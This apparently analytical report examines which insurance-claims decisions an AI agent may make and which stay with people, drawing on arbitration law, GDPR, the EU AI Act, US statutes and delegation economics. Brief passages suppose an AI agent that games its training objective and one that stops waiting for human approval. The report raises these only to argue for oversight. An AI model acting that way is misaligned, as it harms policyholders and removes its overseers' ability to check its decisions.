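A tribunal exceeds its mandate when it decides something that the parties did not submit to it. A court can then set aside that part of the award, and a court in another country can refuse to enforce that part under the New York Convention, the 1958 treaty on foreign awards. The Kluwer article argues that a detailed statement of the issues almost removes the chance of a spurious challenge on this ground, but two Singapore cases suggest that the matter is more complicated.

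*CAJ v CAI* concerned a project that two companies had completed 99 days late. The companies did not claim an extension of time until their closing written submissions. Charis Wang, a Singapore lawyer, reports that the tribunal allowed them 25 days, relying on the evidence and "its experience in these matters". That reduced the damages they owed by about 20 million Singapore dollars. The Singapore Court of Appeal, in *2021 SGCA 102* (2021), agreed with the lower court that the tribunal had exceeded its jurisdiction and breached natural justice (the other side's right to a fair hearing). The extension did not appear in the pleadings (the parties' formal statements of case), the terms of reference or the lists of issues.

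The terms of reference helped to show that the extension had never been part of the case, but they did not decide the outcome alone. The law firm Debevoise (2021) explains that the court did not regard the defence as a "new claim" under the ICC rules. The court held that the tribunal should have asked both sides whether to allow an amendment to the pleadings. The extension was missing from the pleadings too, so the result would probably have been the same without terms of reference.

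The terms of reference had a larger role in *CBX v CBZ*, which arose from the sale of shares in a company with an indirect interest in wind farms. The parties had agreed that the terms would contain no list of issues. The buyers objected that they had no reasonable chance to argue about whether they owed certain remaining amounts on future dates. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Limits, Latitude, and Lacunae* notes that the court observed that the terms were still subject to the ICC's rule on new claims. The Court of Appeal reversed the first judge and set aside several awards, so leaving out the list had not freed the tribunal to decide whatever it chose. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore Court of Appeal sets aside ICC awards made in excess of jurisdiction* (2021) draws a lesson from the case about late or badly pleaded claims.

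Haridi and Bizard, members of the ICC Court, expect the 2026 rules to raise difficult questions in such cases. Judges used to have an agreed summary of the dispute, but will now have to work out the tribunal's mandate from the written submissions, the procedural orders and the restriction on new claims. The law firm DWF also notes that no formal mechanism now fixes the scope of a dispute. *CAJ v CAI* suggests that judges can manage with clear pleadings. A case in which the parties have revised their positions several times would be a harder test, but courts have had little opportunity to face one because the oldest cases under the new rules are only six months old.

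### Whether it was worth the cost

Before the ICC acted, critics had argued that other tools now served the same purpose as terms of reference. Carlevaris (2020), in *Who (Still) Needs Terms of Reference?*, concluded that the document's historical function was obsolete and that a future version of the rules might abolish it or make it optional. Two years later, *W(h)ither Institutional Terms of Reference?* called the document "all but superfluous" because parties no longer needed it to prove consent or to help enforce an award.

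Law firms also raise practical complaints. Clifford Chance (2026) reports that many users thought terms of reference added cost and complexity without materially narrowing the dispute. Homburger notes that the need for signatures often caused delay when a party was absent or obstructive. According to Pillsbury, parties had to argue about how to define a dispute before they had developed the evidence and legal theories.

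The Kluwer article defends defining the issues early with an example from an Australian state supreme court, where its author had worked. The court asked the parties to agree on a list of issues, ideally yes-or-no questions in logical order. Writing the questions pushed the parties to abandon weak arguments. The order helped too, because answering one question could make a later one unnecessary. Such a list would avoid the problem with the faulty machine, because the question about the fault would come up only if the complaint had been made in time. The article adds that companies new to each other's business need such guidance more than companies with a long relationship.

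Mills also values the document for making each side recognise the other's position, although she says this rarely leads to a settlement. Pillsbury thinks the document may still save time and money in disputes with several parties or contracts. In other cases, the firm expects the reform's success to depend on whether the case management conference becomes a serious discussion of how to run the case or a routine scheduling call.

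The critics seem to have the better argument for ordinary two-party cases. They object mostly to compulsory signatures and premature lists of issues, and a tribunal can hold the early discussion that the defenders value without either.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Terms of reference governed one dispute, usually about past events, until the arbitration ended. The insurer and the claims company are setting a boundary for continuing work, with 10,000 new claims a month and an agent whose underlying model may change. The warning about lists therefore applies more strongly to them. If experienced lawyers could not reliably list the issues in a dispute about the past, the two companies are even less likely to list every decision their agent will face.

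Mills's remedy, listing a few central items and then adding general words, is riskier in the insurance contract than in an arbitration. In an arbitration, the general words leave further issues to a tribunal, and the 2026 rules bar the tribunal from delegating its decisions, even to its own secretary. Similar words in the insurance contract could leave such issues to the claims company's software.

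The companies still need a written boundary, even though the ICC dropped terms of reference. The ICC could do so because the pleadings and procedural orders already contained most of the same information, but the insurance contract has no such backup. If it does not reserve claim refusals for a person, an arbitrator later deciding whether the agent went too far will have little to compare the agent's records with. Haridi and Bizard's concern about a missing reference point therefore applies more strongly here than in arbitration.

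The remedies also differ. If the losing party in an arbitration will not pay, the winner has to ask a court to enforce the award, and the court can check whether the tribunal exceeded its mandate. An AI agent with access to the payment system and the letter templates acts immediately. At the invented rate of 800 refusals a month, an agent that stopped waiting for human approval would send about 370 refusals in two weeks. The company that challenged the award in *CAJ v CAI* had about 20 million Singapore dollars at stake, which was reason enough to go to court, but a policyholder wrongly refused $900 for a carpet probably won't sue.

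Unlike opponents in an arbitration, the two companies both earn money while the work continues, and neither gains much from delaying the first agreement. That can change when the claims company wants to give the agent more to do. If every change needs the insurer's signature, the insurer, like a respondent under the 1988 rules, can demand something in return for its consent. The ICC solved this by letting the tribunal decide, but two companies in the middle of a contract have no tribunal unless they appoint someone to fill that role.

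Whoever decides could borrow the distinction between a new claim and a new argument. If a new model reads handwritten invoices more accurately, the agent is doing the same document check better. If the agent starts phoning builders and bargaining over prices, that is a new task, and the companies should have to approve it. The factors in Article 25 would need some changes, because continuing work has no equivalent to the stage of an arbitration. The nature and cost of the new task would still be relevant, but it might be better to replace the stage with the number of open claims the change would affect partway through processing.

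Mills says that a party who did not sign the terms of reference is not limited by their description of its claims. Similarly, the two companies can agree that an AI agent may refuse claims, but they cannot waive a policyholder's legal right to have a person decide, because the policyholder is not a party to their agreement.

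## Decisions that the parties may not hand over by agreement

Before the insurer and the claims company negotiate which decisions stay with people, they should find out which ones the law already requires a person to make. Most of the mandatory rules are narrow, and some that seem to reserve a decision for a person only require that a person be able to intervene.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

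The broadest rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Companies don't have this right, so Article 22 probably applies if the agent refuses a homeowner's claim for a flooded kitchen, but does not apply if it refuses the same claim from a limited company that runs a bakery.

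There are three exceptions:

- The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Only the policyholder can give that consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the agent may decide first, but the policyholder can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, so somebody must be ready to reconsider it. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information.

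The exceptions greatly affect staffing. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent proposes 1,500 reduced payments a month as well as the 800 refusals. Checking all 2,300 at 15 minutes each would take 575 hours. If an exception applied and one in ten policyholders asked for a person to check the decision, checking would take only 57.5 hours.

Much therefore depends on what "necessary" means. European data protection authorities do not consider automation necessary if a less intrusive method would work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would then no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where national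 governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the Parliament come next. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

Having a person sign off at the end does not always avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how the agency had reached the score, it gave only a general outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly"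 on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

The insurer and the claims company divide their work in much the same way. If the agent recommends 800 refusals and the insurer's employee accepts 796, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. But the judgment sets no percentage, and an employee may agree that often because the agent is usually right. SCHUFA was responsible for its own use of the data, but a claims company normally processes data on the insurer's behalf, so the insurer would probably be responsible for both the recommendation and the decision.

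### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also requires human involvement, but of another kind. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out in full, applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
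- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Under Article 14, a high-risk system could in principle issue thousands of decisions without anyone approving each one, provided the oversight matched the risk. The article comes closest to reserving a decision for people in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law may waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

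The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and public benefits. A private company's system in use by then will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A company that replaces the model behind its agent every few months could lose this exemption if a new model counts as a significant change.

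The claims agent appears to fall outside the high-risk class anyway. For insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. The European Commission gives claims management as an example of a use that is not covered, even when the system checks whether a health insurance claim is valid or how much to pay. By contrast, a system that flags possible fraud in applications for public sickness benefits is high-risk, even though a human case handler investigates each flag. Nearly the same software could therefore be high-risk in a benefits office but not at an insurer.

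### AI systems that help decide disputes

Point 8(a) of Annex III also covers AI systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, "or to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) examines the draft guidelines that the Commission issued in May. Under the guidelines, arbitration is covered because an award binds the parties, but mediation usually is not. A system that does either research or application is covered, although point 8(a) joins the two with "and". Arbitrators who use such a system are its *deployers*, the Act's term for professional users. Their duties, listed in Migliorini and Moreira's *Clashing Frameworks* (2025), include assigning trained people to oversee the system and keeping its logs. Point 8(a) does not apply when the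 parties' own lawyers use AI for their submissions.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a system that drafts the reasoning of a judgment as high-risk, but not one that transcribes a hearing or builds a chronology from the evidence. In another of its examples, a system that sorts incoming cases by subject qualifies for an exemption, but loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a case is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that human intervention does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

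The Act permits high-risk systems that meet its requirements, so point 8(a) does not ban AI arbitrators. However, Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret the law but creates no obligation of its own.

Handling an insurance claim is not dispute resolution in this sense, because the insurer is not an impartial body. Point 8(a) could apply to the two companies only if they went to arbitration themselves. Even then, the draft guidelines leave open whether the Act applies when the arbitrators live outside the EU but one party is inside it.

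### US laws that name the person who decides

Several US states more directly reserve a specific decision for people. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide what is medically necessary. Insurers can't avoid the law by working through another company's AI system.

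Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, also regulates how the person decides. An insurer's medical director must individually review each medical-necessity denial, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. In the terms used earlier, California gives formal authority to the professional, while Arizona also tries to secure real authority.

Since September 2025, Texas's SB 815 has barred companies that review medical treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". They can still use one for administrative support and fraud detection. "Partly" could cover a lot, because an automated summary that leaves out the patient's best evidence may influence a denial as much as a recommendation does.

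All three laws concern medical care, so they do not cover ordinary property claims. A claims company that adds health insurance in these states would need a different boundary for health claims.

### The arbitrator's personal mandate

Arbitration law developed its rules on delegation for human assistants. Tribunals often appoint a secretary to organise documents and help with drafting, and parties sometimes suspect the secretary of deciding the case. In the English case *P v Q* (2017), a tribunal's chairman meant to email his secretary for a reaction to one party's latest submission, but sent the message to that party's law firm by mistake. That party asked the court to remove the other two arbitrators, arguing that they had left too much to the secretary.

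The judge, Popplewell, refused. He thought it safest not to ask a secretary for views on the merits, but found that asking did not prove the arbitrators had failed to think for themselves. Addleshaw Goddard quotes his description of a tribunal's "non-delegable and personal decision-making function" and expects English courts to treat AI tools in a similar way. If an arbitrator delegates the decision, a party can ask the court to remove the arbitrator under section 24 of the Arbitration Act 1996, or challenge the award under section 68 for serious irregularity.

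The ICC has more detailed rules. Article 44 of its 2026 rules lets a tribunal appoint a secretary who works under its direction and meets the same standards of independence, impartiality and confidentiality as an arbitrator. Wolters Kluwer's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* explains that an accompanying ICC Note separates permitted from forbidden help. A secretary may draft procedural orders and the factual parts of an award for the tribunal to review, do legal research, and check citations and dates. The tribunal may not delegate the decision itself, so even with a secretary's notes, the arbitrators must read the file themselves and write their own decisions.

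Neither text mentions AI, but the article argues that both apply to it because the ICC's test depends on the task, not on who performs it. The analogy between AI and a secretary works well for research and checking, but less well for factual drafting. A secretary who summarises 5,000 pages has at least read them and can tell the arbitrator which witness seemed evasive. An arbitrator who receives a fluent summary from software within a minute may feel less need to go back to the file.

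Delegation is also difficult to prove. In *LaPaglia v Valve*, a Californian case, a video game buyer alleged that an arbitrator had left the writing of an award to AI. *Fabrication and Delegation* (Bell, 2025) describes the evidence: the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for a short article about an aviation club, the award contained statements that appeared nowhere in the record, and ChatGPT's output rated one passage as probably written by AI. None of this shows whether the arbitrator or AI decided the case. Fabricated authorities are easier to prove, and in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* a court set aside an award that relied on them.

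### Whether consent can validate a machine's decision

If both sides agree to let a machine decide, it is less clear whom the ban on delegation protects. That depends partly on whether they appoint a person who then passes the decision to a machine or appoint the machine from the start.

The Wolters Kluwer article on the ICC rules holds that an arbitrator may not delegate the decision even with the parties' consent, because deciding is the job they gave her. Similarly, under section 26(1) of the English Arbitration Act, an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends at death, and the parties cannot agree otherwise. The restriction also makes practical sense, because the parties chose this arbitrator for her judgment and checked her for conflicts of interest, and a court that enforces the award relies on her signature as evidence that she made the decision.

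But the parties created the arbitrator's mandate and can normally change it. If they tell her in writing to adopt the machine's result, she is following their instructions when she does so. They would probably have to arbitrate outside the ICC, since its Note forbids the arrangement. The personal nature of the mandate is therefore a strong reason why an arbitrator may not hand over the decision on her own initiative, but a weaker reason why the parties may not choose another decision-maker.

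The case for letting parties appoint a machine as arbitrator rests on party autonomy, the principle that people who arbitrate can design their own procedure. Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, points out that the New York Convention mentions an arbitrator only twice and never requires a human one. Article V(1)(d) allows a court to refuse an award if the tribunal's composition departed from the parties' agreement, but a machine chosen by both sides would comply with it. Article V(2)(b) also allows refusal on grounds of public policy, but courts generally require a conflict with the country's most basic ideas of morality and justice. Ng and Benedetti del Rio, whom Bell quotes, find it hard to see such a conflict when both sides agreed to an algorithm.

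Practitioners are divided. In Er, Smiley and colleagues' *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (2025), Smiley and Rogers expect party autonomy to lead courts eventually to uphold clauses that entrust even judgments of fairness to AI-assisted decision-making. They were discussing the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. A human arbitrator reviews and signs each of its awards, so that system does not settle the question.

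National laws are the clearest obstacle to appointing a machine as arbitrator. According to Bell, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Scotland require arbitrators to be natural persons, while Australia does not. Richman and Sabbath, also writing in Er and colleagues, add the United Arab Emirates and France, but Bell notes that the French rule covers only domestic arbitration, so it may not affect an international case heard in Paris. A court in a country with such a rule could set aside a machine's award, and other countries could then refuse to enforce it.

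Even without such a rule, Bell sees several public policy objections. A machine may have learned a bias from past awards, and the parties cannot look for signs of that bias in its questions, as they can with a person. Its stated reasons may not reflect how it reached the result. No one bears responsibility for the decision as a human arbitrator does, and a court might consider human judgment essential to public confidence in justice.

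Some of these objections are stronger than others. Parties can test a machine for bias on a thousand invented disputes, a test no human arbitrator would agree to. The UNCITRAL Model Law lets parties agree that the arbitrator need not give reasons at all. One study Bell cites on poor explanations tested GPT-3, which is several generations old. English law also protects arbitrators from being sued unless they act in bad faith, so they are less accountable than the argument implies. The concern about public confidence is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on how well the machine performs.

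In a country that does not require a human arbitrator, the autonomy argument seems the better one for two companies with lawyers and a dispute about money. Migliorini and Moreira likewise want the EU to exempt commercial arbitration, wholly or partly, from the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because those rules restrict the parties' freedom to design their procedure. The autonomy argument is much weaker for a policyholder whose only consent was accepting twenty pages of standard terms.

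The two companies could also avoid the question by agreeing that a program's calculation fixes the monthly fee as an ordinary contract term, not as an award. If one refused to pay, the other would have to sue for breach of contract and could not use the Convention to enforce the result abroad.

### The seven steps under German law

Germany has used the GDPR's second exception for insurance. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act allows a fully automated decision on an insurance payout if the insurer grants the policyholder's request. A separate provision covers fixed fee scales for medical treatment. The German legislature would hardly have needed this section unless it thought Article 22 applied to payouts.

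The table assumes a homeowner's property claim with no health data.

| Step | What the law may reserve | What the companies can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Nothing | Whether the agent works alone |
| 2. Document check | Nothing directly | Whether the agent works alone |
| 3. Coverage | The finding itself, if it leads to refusal almost automatically | Whether the agent proposes a finding |
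| 4. Amount | A figure below the claim, if the reviewer nearly always accepts it | Whether the agent proposes a figure |
| 5. Fraud referral | Usually nothing, but perhaps a referral that blocks payment for months | Which signs of fraud trigger a referral |
| 6. Refusal | The decision, unless the contract or consent exception applies | Who reviews it, and how |
| 7. Settlement | Any payment below the claim, on the same terms as refusal | Whether the agent pays claims in full by itself |

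The entries for coverage and amount are uncertain because the agent's proposal could count as a decision under the *SCHUFA* judgment. The companies can reduce that risk by giving the reviewer the documents as well as the agent's conclusion, and enough time to disagree with it. For refusals and reduced payments, an insurer could rely on the contract exception and offer human review only on request. But regulators read "necessary" strictly, so it would be safer to reserve both for people from the start and accept the 575 hours.

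Article 22 does not protect a limited company such as the bakery, so German data protection law would let the agent refuse the bakery's claim without human review. But if the agent runs on a Claude or OpenAI model, the supplier's usage terms require a person to review the refusal.

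## Choosing which of the other decisions to reserve

The law leaves most of the seven steps open. For each open step, the insurer and the claims company have to ask whether a person would improve the result by more than the person costs. Economists have studied a simpler form of this choice since the 1970s.

### Delegating to someone who knows more

The literature starts with Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*. In it, a principal has to make a decision, an agent knows the relevant facts, and the two want somewhat different outcomes. (In economics, an agent is anyone who acts for somebody else, so the word covers both the claims company and its software.) The principal cannot use payments to make the agent want what she wants, so she can only choose how much to let the agent decide.

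Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, sets out the standard case with three symbols:

- x is the right decision from the principal's point of view. It lies between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the agent knows it.
- a is the decision actually taken. The principal loses (a − x)², so a miss twice as large costs her four times as much.
- b is the agent's bias. The agent wants the decision to be x + b.

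Suppose x is the correct payment on a claim, on a scale where 1 means $10,000, and the agent's bias b is 0.1. An agent free to choose the payment then pays $1,000 too much every time, and the insurer's loss is b², or 0.01. An insurer that decides without any information does best by paying everyone $5,000, the middle of the range. Its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegation is therefore better as long as b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.29. The insurer should accept a constant overpayment of up to about $2,890, because paying everyone $5,000 misses the correct amount by about that much on a typical claim.

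The insurer could also ask the agent for a recommendation and then decide for itself, but this works badly in this model. The insurer would mark down the agent's figures because it knows they are too high, and the agent would inflate them further in response. With a bias of 0.1, the agent can credibly report only whether a claim is worth less or more than $3,000. The insurer then pays $1,500 or $6,500, and its average loss is 0.031, about three times the loss from delegating. Ottaviani shows that in this model delegation beats advice whenever the advice contains any information.

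Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds more generally that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent instead of asking for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

This argument against human sign-off applies less strongly to the insurer than to Dessein's principal, because the insurer's employee can open the invoices and form a view, while the principal has only the agent's word. Software also doesn't necessarily inflate its figures because it expects a correction, although a claims company could produce much the same effect by tuning its agent for a high approval rate. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) raises a separate concern, that a system that selects the options can gain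 real authority even if managers still give final approval.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) point out in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that Dessein's result can also fail when the size of the conflict depends on facts that only the agent sees. They tested such a case in a laboratory, where a manager and a worker had to choose one of three projects and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. A manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 70%, two if it is between about 52% and 70%, and only one if it is lower.

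Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits as the chance of conflict rose. But many kept the decision and relied on the worker's messages, and the chance of conflict had no clear effect on that choice. Messages were more useful than the simplest version of the theory predicts, since workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed. An AI agent's bias may well vary in the same way. The agent could value storm damage fairly and still be biased about suspected fraud. The insurer should then set the boundary by type of decision instead of trusting or distrusting the agent as a whole.

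### What bias means for an AI agent

The bias can come from the company that supplies the agent. Paying it a flat fee for each closed file rewards quick overpayment, while paying it a share of any savings rewards underpayment. The bias can also come from training. Tomašev and colleagues describe *reward misspecification*, in which designers give a system an incomplete objective, and *reward hacking*, in which the system scores well by exploiting loopholes in the objective. An agent trained to keep complaints low could learn to pay whoever argues most.

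Firms can reduce a bias as well as guard against it. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) lists training, screening and internal controls among the ways to reduce it. For the insurer, changing the claims company's fee may be cheaper than paying people to correct the biased decisions the fee encourages.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) object that the classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. They treat the agent's accuracy, values and *reach* (the acts available to it) as uncertain. They prove that letting an agent decide every possible problem requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating particular kinds of decision can make sense even if the agent is considerably misaligned.

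Their example is a bet on rain at odds nobody knows yet. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The adviser is so underconfident that it reports 60% when rain is certain and 40% when rain is impossible. Whatever the odds turn out to be, she can expect to do at least as well letting the adviser decide as deciding herself, and better if the odds are near even. But even when rain is certain, the adviser will turn down a bet that risks 90 cents to win 10, which she would accept if she had the adviser's information. Similarly, an insurer could let an agent decide one type of claim even if it would not accept the agent's judgment in general.

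Reach matters because an agent that can do more encounters different problems. Once the claims agent can telephone builders, it may have to deal with one who threatens to walk off the job, which never happens when it only reads invoices. A good record on invoices is little evidence that it would handle that call well.

### Limits on what the agent may choose

Between full delegation and none, the insurer can let the agent choose within limits. Holmström's solution for the standard case is a cap at 1 − b, or $9,000 when the bias is 0.1. The agent reaches the cap when the right payment is between $8,000 and $10,000, and $9,000 is the insurer's best guess for a claim in that range. With a bias of 0.25, a cap of $7,500 cuts the average loss from 0.063 to 0.042. With a cap, some delegation remains worthwhile until the bias reaches 0.5, while full delegation stops being worthwhile at 0.29.

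A cap helps only against an agent that overpays. If the claims company earns a share of savings, the danger is that it will underpay, and the insurer should reserve decisions to refuse or reduce payments. An insurer that does not know whether the agent tends to overpay or underpay has reason to set a cap and reserve those decisions.

The calculation also assumes that the insurer knows how often each kind of claim occurs, which it may not when, for example, it starts selling flood cover in a new region. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. The best fixed rule is to delegate fully if the bias is at most 0.5 and not at all if it is higher. No intermediate limit reduces the worst-case loss further. A partly random rule does better. It always allows one low default amount, excludes the amounts just above it, and usually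 also allows a higher range whose limits vary at random. The gap stops the agent from choosing slightly more than the default when the default is about right. At a bias of 0.5, the partly random rule reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17, and it remains optimal if the insurer knows only an upper bound on the bias.

An insurer would struggle to explain to two neighbours with the same damage why a random number had given one of them a lower limit. The default and the gap are easier to adopt. The companies could agree on a standard $300 for spoiled food and let the agent depart from it only for documented losses above $800. But He and colleagues' improvement on full delegation no longer holds without the random limits.

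### What a human review is worth

A person at the insurer can become informed by spending time on the file, so in practice the choice depends on whether the errors prevented would cost more than that time. In an invented example, a human review costs $30, the agent alone makes an error in 2% of claims, and review cuts that to 1%. Reviewing 100 claims costs $3,000 and prevents one error, so reserving the decision for a person saves money only if an error costs more than $3,000.

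In general, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the difference between the two error rates. It rises quickly as the agent improves, because that difference shrinks.

| Agent alone | After review | Errors prevented per 1,000 claims | Reserve if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 10 | $3,000 |
| 1.2% | 1% | 2 | $15,000 |
| 1.2% | 0.6% | 6 | $5,000 |
| 0.9% | 1% | None; review adds 1 | Never |

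If the agent's error rate falls to 1.2% and the reviewed rate stays at 1%, the threshold rises fivefold. But if reviewers still catch half of the agent's errors, the reviewed rate falls to 0.6% and the threshold is only $5,000. In the last row, reviewers overrule correct decisions often enough to make the results worse. The companies therefore need to measure both rates, and again when the model changes.

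They should also measure each type of decision separately, because the overall error rate can be much lower than the rate for one type. An agent that errs in 2% of all claims might be wrong in 10% of its refusals. If review halves that second rate, refusals are worth checking whenever an error costs more than $600.

The effect of human review gets harder to measure as agents improve. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2% error rate from a 1% rate at the usual level of statistical significance, the companies would need about 2,300 reviewed claims and 2,300 unreviewed ones. Telling 1.2% from 1% takes about 43,000 in each group, or more than eight months of claims, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then. Somebody also has to establish the right answer for every claim.

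### What the sum leaves out

The threshold depends on whose losses count. Suppose the agent refuses a valid claim for $8,000. If one policyholder in ten contests such a refusal and wins, at an extra cost to the insurer of $2,000, the insurer pays $1,000 on average instead of the $8,000 it owed. An insurer that counted only its own money would never pay for a review, because the error saves it money. The two companies should use the full loss, including the policyholder's, but neither has much reason to insist on it.

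Some losses can't be expressed as a single figure. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for irreversible acts, such as sending an external email, than for reversible ones, such as drafting it. An underpayment is easy to correct if the policyholder complains within a month. A family that sold its house after a wrongful refusal can't get it back, even if the insurer later pays in full. The companies can wait for complaints about mistakes that are easy to correct, provided that the people affected can notice them.

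The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a misread exclusion that affects 4% of claims produces 400 mistakes in a month. Reviewing a sample works better here than reserving every decision. A random sample of 100 claims would have a 98% chance of including at least one mistake and would cost $3,000 to review, compared with $300,000 for all 10,000. The reviewer still has to recognise the mistake, so it helps if she reads the policy before she sees the agent's answer.

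Another reason to reserve decisions is that staff who stop deciding claims will eventually be unable to check them. The 1% in the second column of the table depends on reviewers who know the work. One remedy is to have adjusters decide a few hundred claims a month from scratch, including simple ones. The $30 the insurer spends on each keeps people who could take over if the agent failed or the claims company went out of business, even if it looks wasteful given the agent's current error rate.

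### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some people would want a human to decide even if the agent never made a mistake. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reprints the abstract of a working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley, who surveyed Americans about 940 occupations to distinguish two kinds of objection. Objections based on performance fade as a technology improves, while objections of principle persist however good it becomes. The companies can apply a similar test by asking whether they would still reserve each decision if the agent's error rate were zero.

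Accountability is one reason that may pass the test. When an insurer refuses to pay for a burnt kitchen, the policyholder can reasonably expect somebody to answer for it. That person needs enough time and authority to change the outcome, or she only takes the blame. But accountability doesn't always require a person to decide each claim. A named manager can answer for the rules the agent follows. That may be enough for small payments, but it seems too little for refusing to pay for rebuilding a house.

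Legitimacy concerns whether the people who lose accept the decision as properly made. There is some evidence that explanation can help. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about research from University College Dublin, reports that explaining how the AI works increased trust in unfavourable court rulings and reduced people's intention to appeal. The rulings were AI-assisted, so the finding may not apply to a refusal that no person made. Fewer appeals also have a drawback, because a wrongly refused policyholder who trusts the explanation will not contest the refusal.

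The affected person may also want to be heard. A policyholder whose damage is hard to photograph may want to describe it to someone who can respond and change the result. The companies can offer these conversations without reviewing every file. If one in ten of the 800 refused policyholders asks for a conversation, and each conversation takes an hour, the total is 80 hours a month, compared with 200 for checking every refusal. But people who are ill, busy or unsure of the language are less likely to ask.

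These reasons are easy to misuse. A claims company that bills by the hour could justify any review as a matter of accountability. Writing down the reason for each reserved decision would help, because a decision reserved only for accuracy should go to the agent once the agent is accurate enough, while one reserved on principle should stay with people.

### Where people want a person to decide

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents across nine areas of life. People were more willing to hand over tasks in communication and travel than in mental health, physical health and professional work. Many said in their own words that they wanted an agent to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or had the final say. Respondents who feared that automating an activity would make it less fulfilling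 wanted less automation, whereas privacy worries made no separate difference once the researchers allowed for other factors. The concern about fulfilment applies more to keeping a therapy journal than to filing an insurance claim, which few people enjoy.

Participants in a health care study reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) also wanted AI in a supporting role and people to make the final decision. *Position* (2026), which argues for AI systems that reason as people do, asked respondents to assume that several systems were equally accurate. Of these respondents, 86.6% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the one with human-like reasoning. Imagining one such situation is easy, but the result does suggest that people care about more than accuracy.

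The main objection to basing a boundary on such preferences is that they change with experience. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more automation of it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) similarly reports greater trust among arbitration professionals who use AI regularly. Neither finding shows that use creates trust, because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. The association also offers its own AI arbitrator, so it has an interest in concluding that trust grows with experience.

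Preferences have also shifted toward keeping decisions with people. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and a similar number in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. The surveys are more than three years old, and the systems people had in mind were far weaker than today's, but the results are still evidence against the assumption that resistance fades once a technology becomes familiar.

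None of this settles what a homeowner wants when an insurer is about to refuse her claim. The insurer could find out cheaply by offering some policyholders a choice between an immediate answer from the automated agent and a slower one from a person, then recording which they choose and whether they would choose it again.

### Sorting the seven steps

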